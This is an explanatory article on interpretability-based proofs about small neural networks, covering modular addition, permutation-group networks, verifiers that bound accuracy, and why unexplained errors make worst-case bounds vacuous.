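The ReLUs in an MLP are a harder obstacle to a short proof than anything in the max-of-four network. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, so we can't find a neuron's response to two inputs together by adding its responses to each. Gross agreed on AXRP that checking a network with nonlinear steps like these takes about as much work as running it on every input, unless we understand what those steps do.

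Yip and colleagues looked for that understanding in networks that do modular addition, which many researchers thought they already understood.

### Adding on a clock face

The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each smaller than a prime number p, and output the remainder when the sum is divided by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The network first memorized those pairs and started getting the others right only after around 10,000 passes through the data. To explain this delay, known as *grokking*, the researchers worked out how the trained network adds.

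The explanation is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, although 12 isn't prime. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Each hour is 30°, which puts 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock.

The network stores each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. Two standard identities then give the point for the sum. With A = 300° and B = 90°:

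```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1   = 0.5
```

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, only slightly below the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart, where a step is 1/113 of a turn. These step counts are called *frequencies*. If all five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number just above it about −2.

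Nanda and colleagues found that sums of such cosines account for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's loss, a measure of its error, much higher. Keeping only those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

### The pizza method

The clock method has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with p = 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them. Those networks could only add the two embeddings together before the MLP, but they still learned modular addition perfectly, using what Zhong and colleagues called the pizza algorithm.

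This method starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), in the direction 15°, which is half of the 30° we want. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to 1, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, 195°. All pairs that add to 1 have midpoints on the line through the center at 15° and 195°, and doubling either angle gives the direction of 1.

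The MLP therefore has to double an angle. It can do this approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation gives 0.71 instead of 0.87 at 15°, and it is exact at multiples of 45°.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the scores shrink as the midpoint approaches the center. With k for the frequency, converted to an angle, the scores for an answer c are:

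```
clock:  cos(k(a + b − c))
pizza:  |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))
```

No two of 59 evenly spaced points on a circle are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network's embedding, accuracy was 32.8%; with three circles, it was 91.4%. For each circle alone, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

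Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles. Some later work emphasizes what the networks have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both implement an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from several remainders. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2026) reports similar representations across hundreds of modular addition circuits.

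### The black box in the middle

Both accounts passed their authors' tests but left the MLP as a black box. Nanda and colleagues showed that the cosine and sine of the summed angle are present in the neurons' outputs, but not how the neurons compute them. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of 44 neurons, plotted the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and saw that it closely matched 8 cos(2t + 2). But their account does not explain why the outputs of neurons with such irregular-looking weights should add up to a cosine.

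A proof based on such an account has to run the MLP on all 3,481 pairs when p is 59. For each pair, each of the 512 neurons multiplies 128 numbers by its weights, for a total of about 228 million multiplications. Yip and colleagues wanted a proof whose length is proportional to the number of weights plus the number of input pairs, which is about 69,000 here. The saving would grow with p.

### Neurons as rectangles

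Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with constant attention and p = 59, and all of them learned to add every pair correctly. The one they studied most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most of its neurons, one frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the input, and one frequency accounts for over 98% of the variation in the output weights. These two frequencies are almost always the same, so the neurons fall into four groups by frequency.

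Neurons in the same group differ mainly in their *phase*, an angle φ that determines which midpoints activate them. If the midpoint is in direction θ, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(θ + φ)). The neuron's output weight for answer c follows a cosine with its own phase, which Yip and colleagues found to be almost exactly 2φ.

To see why that helps, imagine a group of 12 neurons on the clock, with phases 30° apart. For 10 and 3, θ is 15°. Leaving out the midpoint's distance from the center, which is the same for all of them, the six active neurons contribute the following to the logit for 1:

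| Phase φ | Activation, cos(15° + φ) | Weight for answer 1, cos(30° + 2φ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° | 0.259 | −0.866 | −0.224 |
| −60° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| −30° | 0.966 | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| 0° | 0.966 | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| 30° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.259 | −0.866 | −0.224 |

We can treat each product as the height of a rectangle 30° wide, or 0.524 in radians. The total area, counting negative heights as negative area, is 0.641. With more and more neurons, the rectangles would fill the area under a smooth curve, and the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

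```
∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),   φ from −π to π
```

For the right answer this is 0.667, so even 12 neurons come within 4% of it. The result has the same form as the clock formula, but the network never multiplies anything that depends on a by anything that depends on b. The MLP does numerical integration, with one rectangle per neuron. In the trained network, the rectangles have different widths, which depend on the size of each neuron's weights.

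Yip and colleagues call this way of analyzing a layer the *infinite-width lens*. It requires that a single variable, here the phase, order the neurons, that each neuron's weight roughly match the gap between its neighbors, and that the curve change smoothly from one neuron to the next.

The integral also removes the need to check each input separately. Choosing different numbers to add changes θ, which slides the first factor around the circle. If we change the answer to match, the second factor slides by the same amount and the area stays the same. Gross told AXRP that most of what is left to prove is that the area is positive. It is positive with ReLU, but it would be zero for every answer without a nonlinear function. He said the same symmetry inspired Wu and colleagues' explanation of networks that combine shuffles.

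### The error bound

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so the proof has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2, and their bound is for the |x|/2 term. The x/2 term is linear, so a proof could handle it with tables, as in the max-of-four network.

The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve can differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences over all the rectangles bounds the total error. Yip and colleagues then add a term for output phases that aren't exactly 2φ. The calculation doesn't involve a, b or c, so they do it only once, and the work is proportional to the number of neurons.

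They express the error as a fraction of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous, because assuming that the neurons contribute nothing would do as well.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The guarantees are non-vacuous but 11 to 16 times the actual error. The bound assumes that every rectangle is wrong in the same direction, whereas many of the errors cancel in the network. Gross said on AXRP that nobody understands why the network's choice of phases makes the errors cancel so well. The phases are unevenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between them average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as irregular as if the phases were random.

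In 100 of the 151 other networks, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. The remaining networks, about a third, failed this first test of whether the explanation fits. The 100 that passed contained 358 groups of neurons, and in 295 of those groups the actual errors were all below 0.1. For these 295 groups, the median error bound was 47% of the integral's average size and 99% of the bounds were non-vacuous, so the method works where the explanation fits.

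### What remained unproved

Yip and colleagues did not prove a bound on the network's logits or its accuracy. With p = 59, the integral for the nearest wrong answer at any one frequency is within 1% of the integral for the right answer, so an error bound of 48% or more is too loose to distinguish them. A proof of accuracy would have to combine all four frequencies and include the terms this bound leaves out, such as the linear half of the ReLU, the path that bypasses the MLP, and the weaker frequencies in each neuron.

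The short running time also applies only to the error calculation, once we know the phases and widths. Yip and colleagues had not yet built a simplified description of the MLP that they could check against the weights in fewer than p × 512 steps (about 30,000), though they expected this to be fairly straightforward. They also had not built a description of the whole network that they could check in time proportional to its number of weights.

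Although these networks supposedly use the pizza method, the clock formula fits their complete logits better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 compared with 0.86. For the |x| half alone, the pizza formula fits better, at 0.99 compared with 0.85. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one.

On a clock with steps twice as large, 1 and 7 are both at 60°. Reversing that direction gives 240°, the position of their sum, 8, on the original clock. Similarly, 2 and 8 are both at 120°, and reversing gives 300°, the position of 10. The second frequency therefore works best for exactly the pairs where the first fails. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed these extra circles but concluded that they contribute little to the final predictions, since removing them from a trained network only reduced accuracy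 to 99.7%.

Unlike the work on max-of-four, this attempt to shorten a proof led to new insights. It revealed the numerical integration and why a pizza network's logits look like a clock's. But it took a lot of work by hand, and Yip and colleagues think the approach will need automated tools to be practical.

### Later theorems

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that networks of this kind can add correctly, but only for weights the researchers chose themselves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a ReLU network in which each neuron has a separate random phase for each input and an output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases. The probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found is the special case where both inputs have the same phase. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes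 Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for weights that follow cosines or square waves, and *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a ReLU network with embedding weights that resemble the pizza method.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) plots each neuron's output phase against the sum of its input phases in a trained two-layer network, and the points lie close to the diagonal. This makes it more likely that the idealized weights describe what training produces. But a theorem about random phases and increasingly wide layers gives no guarantee for a particular network with 512 neurons, so someone still has to check that network's phases.

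For language models, the nearest equivalent is the proof outline in *Interactions between crosscoder features*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all of a model's layers at once, and each of its units represents a *feature* of the input. If features never interacted, a proof could follow each one through the model separately instead of running every input. But when several features reach the same neuron, the ReLU prevents their effects from adding up. The paper derives a formula for the resulting error, which researchers can use to find the neurons where it is largest. Early in the project, Gross told AXRP that the full bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were inputs.

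## Group operations and two rival explanations put to proof

Addition modulo 59 is an example of what mathematicians call a *group*. Two research teams trained networks on another group, the shuffles of five objects, and published different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues then used proofs to measure how much of the networks' accuracy an explanation could account for.

### From three objects to five

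Three objects can be arranged in a row in six ways, so there are six ways to shuffle them, called *permutations*, counting the one that changes nothing. If we swap the first two places and then the last two, ABC becomes BAC and then BCA. If we swap the last two places first, we get ACB and then CAB. The order of the shuffles therefore matters, unlike the order of numbers in a sum.

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member leaves every other unchanged, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. In a longer chain, it doesn't matter which neighbors we combine first. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a six-member group with the rotations and flips of a triangle, which rearrange its corners in all six ways. The paper's larger example is the moves of a Rubik's Cube.

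The permutations of five objects form a group called S5, which has 120 members. The network receives two of them, x and y, and should output their product xy, the permutation that has the same effect as doing y and then x. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and Wu and colleagues trained on a random sample 40% of that size. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same task and trains on 40% of the pairs.

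The network has one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron has a weight l for every possible x, a weight r for every possible y, and an output weight u for every possible answer z:

```
logit(z) = bias(z) + sum over neurons of u(z) × ReLU( l(x) + r(y) )
```

An explanation has to say what these numbers are and why the right answer gets the highest logit.

### Matrices or blocks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gave the first explanation, which relies on *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The rotations in the clock method for modular addition are an example. A representation that can't be split into smaller ones is *irreducible*, and S5 has seven of these, with matrices ranging from 1×1 to 6×6.

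On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them. For each possible answer z, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of z and adds up the diagonal entries, a sum called the *trace*. The trace is largest when z is the right answer, because the inverse of z then cancels xy. For one of the 4×4 representations, called the standard one, the trace is the number of objects that z and xy put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong answer scores at most 2, because two different shuffles of five objects can agree on at most three.

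In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the embeddings consisted almost entirely of the standard representation and the 1×1 sign representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The traces for these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When the researchers removed the standard matrix for xy from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55. But they couldn't attribute 12% of the variation in the standard neurons to any of the matrices, and suggested it was a by-product of using a ReLU to multiply.

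Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons treat whole blocks of shuffles, or cosets, as the same. For example, we can divide the 120 shuffles into five blocks of 24 according to where they move the object in place 5. One of their example neurons has these weights:

| Place p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
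|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(y), if y moves the object in place 5 to p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| l(x), if x moves the object in place p to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If y moves the object from place 5 to place 2, and x moves it on from place 2 to place 1, the weights are −2 and 2, so they sum to zero and the neuron is off. The weights cancel exactly when xy moves an object from place 5 to place 1. If the neuron is active, xy doesn't make this move, and the output weights favor answers that don't make it either. Because of the ReLU, the neuron is also off when the sum is negative, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can cover those cases. Tests for all 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place are enough to identify any shuffle.

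Stander and colleagues took 128 networks and removed every neuron that didn't fit this pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

The two teams agreed about the sign representation. For the other representations, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies matrices. They argued that the logits resemble traces because the network counts the blocks that z and xy share. For the standard representation, the trace is such a count. They also pointed out that the two accounts can't be equivalent, because S5 has 156 subgroups, each with its own division into blocks, but only seven irreducible representations.

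They also pointed out that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict. Wu and colleagues got the same result with networks that add modulo 53, which can't use cosets. They explain it by splitting ReLU(t) into t/2 and |t|/2. In the S5 networks the t/2 parts cancel across neurons, so the change roughly doubles the activations and raises the probability the networks assign to right answers.

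Both accounts describe real patterns in the weights, but Wu and colleagues found gaps in each. The matrix account does not explain the ReLU step. The coset account requires a neuron's weights to sum to zero when the product is in a certain block, but does not specify the sum for other products. If that sum were often close to zero too, the neuron would be of little use. The account also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the biases.

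### Sets of vectors that trade places

Wu and colleagues combined the two accounts using a *ρ-set*, their term for a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. For three objects, the corners of an equilateral triangle are a ρ-set, because each of the six rotations and flips moves every corner to a corner. For S5 and its standard representation, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In networks trained on shuffles of four objects, the vectors they extracted from the weights form a tetrahedron.

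The triangle is enough to show how a network can use such a set. Stand it on one side, so that the horizontal positions of its corners are −1, 0 and 1. The idealized network has nine neurons, one for each pair of a starting corner j and a final corner i:

```
activation    = ReLU( position of the corner that x moves to i
                      − position of the corner to which y moves j )
output weight = −2/3 for answers that move j to i, 1/3 for all others
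```

If xy moves j to i, the two positions belong to the same corner and the neuron is off. An active neuron lowers the logits of answers that move j to i, so no active neuron lowers the logit of the right answer. The nine contributions sum to a logit of 1.33 for the right answer and 0.33, 0.33, −0.67, −0.67 and −0.67 for the five wrong answers.

These six numbers are the same for all 36 pairs of inputs, because the penalty for a wrong answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the do-nothing shuffle when z is right. Changing the inputs only changes which answer gets which logit. Wu and colleagues call this property *bi-equivariance*, and it means that one run of the idealized network is enough to find its margin on every input.

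The example neuron from Stander and colleagues fits this description. Its weights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of five vectors along a line. The line can differ between networks, but for the symmetry to hold, all neurons that use the same ρ-set must share the same line. There must also be a neuron for every pair of vectors.

For the input weights of a single neuron, the new account is logically equivalent to the two older ones combined. Wu and colleagues proved that weights that are constant on blocks and come from one irreducible representation must come from a ρ-set. The new account adds an explanation of how the input weights determine the output weights and how the neurons fit together.

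This also explains why networks learned the standard 4×4 representation of S5 more often than the other one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the choice between the two to be arbitrary. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons, which is most of the network.

Later theorems support the account's claims about single neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, in an idealized form of training, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation, with input and output weights related as Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem assumes training on every pair and a network that squares its activations instead of applying ReLU. The paper fully describes how the neurons work together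 only for commutative groups. Marchetti and colleagues prove that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn the representations one at a time.

### Two verifiers

To test the coset and ρ-set explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called a *verifier* for each. Each verifier takes the trained weights and a list of labels that describe each neuron according to the explanation. It returns a lower bound on accuracy that holds even if the labels are wrong. They did not write a separate verifier for the matrix account.

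Both verifiers first use the labels to build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. They then compute a lower bound on its *margin*, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the largest other logit, and an upper bound on how much the differences between the idealized and trained networks could reduce that margin. A pair of inputs passes if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, and the guaranteed accuracy is the share of the 14,400 pairs that pass.

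The coset verifier averages each neuron's input weights over the blocks in its label. Since the explanation doesn't determine how active the neurons are when a product falls outside their block, the verifier uses the lowest activation it finds. It also ignores biases, which are large in practice, so Wu and colleagues trained separate networks without biases to test the verifier fairly.

The ρ-set verifier first checks that the matrices rearrange the vectors in the labels and that neurons in the same circuit share a line. It then constructs the ideal weights and runs the idealized network once.

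To bound the difference between the two networks without computing all 120 logits for every pair, the verifiers use an inequality of this form:

```
difference in any logit
    ≤ (largest output-weight error for one answer) × (size of activations)
    + (largest ideal output weights for one answer) × (error in activations)
    + (largest bias error)
```

Here the size of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The inequality allows for the errors in all 128 neurons pushing a logit in the same direction, but it avoids repeating the work for each pair for every answer. The output layer alone takes about 221 million multiplications by brute force, compared with several million steps for the bound.

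On AXRP, Gross distinguished two things to explain: how the answer can be computed at all, and how this particular network comes to compute it in approximately that way. The symmetry argument deals with the first, while the second requires a lot of fiddly matrix arithmetic and gives less insight.

### One hundred networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different random starting points. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. About half of the networks got a bound close to 100%, including 45 with at least 95%, and most of the others got 0%.

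The coset verifier never produced a bound above 0%. Its idealized networks had positive margins, but the bounds on their distance from the trained networks were much larger than those margins. For one network that Wu and colleagues plotted, the ρ-set verifier proved 100% accuracy, while the coset verifier's bound was 0%.

The speedup of about three is small at this group size, but it should grow for larger groups. Brute force takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the cube of the group's size, while the ρ-set verifier takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the square. These times don't include producing the labels. Wu and colleagues say the most fragile step in labeling is the clustering that recovers each ρ-set's vectors from the weights. They ran the labeling program several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Choosing labels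 this way can't produce a false guarantee, but bad labels can also cause a low bound.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that the explanation failed in two ways. In some networks, neurons in the same circuit measured along different lines, which breaks the symmetry. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, so training may have settled on an inferior solution. Even in these networks, the lines all lay in a single plane, which nobody has explained. In other networks, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with something like the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found in modular addition.

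One or both of these problems affected 45 of the 100 networks, and those 45 all got a bound of essentially 0%. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%.

The explanation works less well for other groups. The same problems affected 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects, although the explanation still gave useful bounds for some networks in each case. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, which reflects how confident the network is in its answers, but didn't get meaningful results even for S5.

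### Gaps in the explanation or in the proof

The failed ρ-set proofs led to the discovery that almost half of the 100 networks worked differently from the rest. The older tests had missed this because all 100 had the patterns that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had described. Gross said on AXRP that whenever he couldn't make a proof shorter, he looked more closely and found something about the network that he hadn't understood.

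But the coset verifier also failed on networks that do have coset structure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They proved that a stricter version of the coset account would guarantee perfect accuracy, but the trained networks don't closely match its extra conditions. Their case against the coset account therefore rests mainly on the gaps they identified in it, and the 0% bounds add little. They wrote both verifiers, and someone who favored the coset account might write one that proves a tighter bound.

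To tell an incomplete explanation from a loose bound, they looked for specific violations of the explanation in the weights. This is convincing for the 45 networks where they found one, especially as those with inconsistent lines also had worse loss. It helps less with the roughly ten networks where they found no violation but the bound was still below 95%. Loose inequalities, bad labels or an unnoticed deviation could explain those low bounds.

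We can check networks this small more directly by running the trained and idealized networks on all 14,400 pairs and comparing the actual difference in their logits with the bound. If the actual difference is small, the explanation is good and the bound is loose. Wu and colleagues did something similar for the networks that passed inspection. When they replaced the trained weights with the ideal ones, the loss went down in every case, which suggests that the ρ-set account leaves out little that matters in those networks. They didn't publish a similar comparison for the coset account, so it remains unclear how much of its failure comes from the explanation and how much from the verifier. If a network has too many inputs to run them all, this check could cover only a sample.

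## Why small unexplained errors make bounds vacuous

The accuracy bounds for the shuffle networks had to allow for all the neurons' errors adding up. In practice errors tend to cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason. Gross and colleagues call errors that no known mechanism accounts for *structureless*, or noise. They found that such errors can be tiny and still ruin a bound, because their worst cases add up and multiply.

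### Adding small errors

Suppose an explanation accounts for everything in a logit except 10,000 small contributions, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 100 or −100. If the signs are as random as coin tosses, the total is typically about 1 in size, because it grows with the square root of the number of contributions.

Suppose the right answer is ahead by 5 logits. With random signs, the contributions would erase that lead about once in 3.5 million tries, so the answer is safe in practice. But a proof that uses only the size of the contributions has to allow for a loss of 100 logits.

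This caution is reasonable because training can give many weights a slight common tendency. If 52.5% of the contributions were negative instead of 50%, the expected total would be −5, and the lead would be gone. We could rule this out for one input by adding up the 10,000 numbers. But they change with the input, so we would have to add them up again for every input, which is brute force.

The gap also widens with size. A million contributions of 0.001 still typically add up to about 1, but their worst case is 1,000.

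### Multiplying through layers

An error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* bounds the result one layer at a time:

```
error after layer n
    ≤ (magnification in layer n) × (error after layer n − 1)
      + new error in layer n
```

A layer's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. If this constant is 1.5 in every layer, an error could grow to about 58 times its original size after ten layers and over 3,000 times after twenty.

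The real growth may be much smaller, because a layer usually magnifies errors most in one direction, and the next layer may shrink errors in that direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer magnifies errors by at most 2, so after ten alternating layers the bound is 1,024 times the original error. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the actual error is unchanged.

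*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) shows how large these bounds can get in a language model. Its method limits the weights throughout training, which sets a bound on the whole model's magnification in advance. For a model with 145 million parameters, limits loose enough to match a standard baseline's performance gave a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true magnification on ordinary inputs must be far smaller, or rounding errors alone would make the output meaningless.

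The crosscoder team had the same problem with a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. They got non-vacuous bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. One reason is that their simplest proof follows only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error. On average, the strongest feature made up 30% of the total. They could raise this to 60% by training the crosscoder differently, and it still reproduced the activations almost as well. But the error terms of current crosscoders are still too large for a useful bound on the full model.

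The crosscoder was also much less accurate in later layers. The team measured the model's performance with the crosscoder's reconstruction on a scale where 0 is the result of setting a layer's output to zero and 1 is the original performance. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder works from the real activations of every layer, so this fall isn't itself an example of compounding. A proof would have to add these new errors to the ones it carried forward from earlier layers.

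### From 1.8 to 97

The max-of-four network is small enough that we can compare the worst-case error with the actual error. Its attention table is a product of four matrices: the embedding, Q, K, and the embedding again. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into one or two rank-one parts and a remainder that looks like random noise. Multiplying these together gives 36 products. All but one contain a rank-one part and take little compute to calculate exactly. The exception is the product of the four remainders.

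The proof requires the largest difference between any two entries in the same row of this last product. In the network studied most closely, it is 1.85. But to find that number, we have to multiply out all four matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

The max-row-difference trick avoids some of this work, but it ignores the minus signs that allow contributions to cancel. If we first multiply the four matrices together into two, we lose the signs only where those two meet. If we can't afford any multiplication of one matrix by another, we have to use the trick at all three places where matrices meet:

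```
largest difference in row r of A1 A2 A3 A4
    ≤ sum over i, j, k of
      |A1[r,i]| × |A2[i,j]| × |A3[j,k]| × (largest difference in row k of A4)
```

We can compute this from right to left. The last matrix gives one number per row, and each earlier matrix turns those numbers into a new list. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of weights, but the calculation discards the sign of every entry in the first three matrices.

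The table compares this method with other ways of bounding the same quantity. The last column expresses each bound in steps between consecutive numbers, such as 41 and 42. One step changes the attention score by about 7 before the network divides the scores by √32.

| Method | Bound on the largest difference | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Twice the largest entry in the product | 2.0 | 0.3 |
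| Max-row-difference trick, used once | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Max-row-difference trick, used three times | 97 | 14 |
| Root of the sum of squares for each matrix, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The actual error is too small to make the network attend more to 41 than to 42, but with a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that 30 gets more attention than 42. The proof can cover only inputs whose largest number is far above the others, and only about a third of random inputs have a gap of at least 16. This is why the guarantee falls to around 30% in the proofs that bound each matrix separately. The bound in the last row of the table is useless, since there are only 63 steps between the smallest number and the largest.

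Even for a plain product of matrices, with no ReLU in between, using the trick once makes the bound about 3 times the true value. Using it three times makes the bound 52 times the true value, a factor of about 3.7 per use. At that rate, ten uses would make the bound almost half a million times the true value.

### Is the error really random?

Gross and colleagues checked whether they had missed some structure in the remainders. They replaced the entries of the four matrices with random values from the same distribution and multiplied the matrices again. Over 100 attempts, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations worse than random.

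The error does have some structure, since it tends to be larger when both the last number and the number receiving attention are large. Gross and colleagues suspect the training data causes this. When the largest number is high, the next one down is usually further below it, so the network can tolerate more noise there, and training does less to remove it.

This structure makes the error larger, so finding it doesn't help the proof. The difference between 1.31 and 1.85 is also negligible next to a bound of 97. The bound is loose mostly because showing that the remainders behave roughly like random matrices takes too much computation.

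Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors fail to compound from layer to layer. They point to work showing that even networks with random initial weights can correct errors. If the only reason is that the weights are typical of random ones, more interpretability research won't find a better explanation, and a proof must still show that these particular weights are typical. One network with a single attention step is little evidence for this conjecture.

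On AXRP, Gross gave an example of how much computation such a check can take. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.03 in magnitude. But to confirm this for a particular set of a million directions, we would have to compare about 500 billion pairs. Gross said a faster check would require either solving open problems in theoretical computer science or choosing the directions systematically instead of at random.

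### Interference between features

Nearly perpendicular directions matter because language models seem to use them to store information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *superposition* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of any other active features. The paper calls this interference.

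Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, and 100 other features of the same strength are active, each with an overlap of 0.03 with it. The interference is typically about 0.3, so the feature is still easy to read, but in the worst case it is 3, which would make the feature unreadable.

The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A ReLU can recover either feature when it is active alone. If both are active at the same strength, they cancel, and the network recovers neither. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 10,000. The average error is therefore tiny, even though the network fails completely in the worst case. A proof could treat this one bad combination as a separate case, but with thousands of features there are far too many combinations to list.

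According to theoretical results from Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout with a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it works for every combination of active features, needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. A more elaborate decoder needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of active features, but it has to solve an optimization problem for each input.

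Interference is harder to remove than noise that has no function. Gross said on AXRP that we can't simply set interference to zero, because the same activity does something important elsewhere in the network.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers don't know a language model's true features and usually estimate them with sparse autoencoders. These never reproduce the model's activations exactly, and some researchers call the missing part dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether this missing part has any structure in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

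They collected about 247,000 activations, subtracted each autoencoder's reconstruction, and used a linear formula to predict the remaining error from the original activation. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error and 70% to 95% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones. Much of the error is therefore systematic.

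The part of the error that the formula couldn't predict was harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed about constant while the autoencoders grew by orders of magnitude, with the number of active units held fixed. A better method of choosing the active units reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. This part also affects the model's behavior. When Engels and colleagues restored the predictable and unpredictable parts separately, each recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

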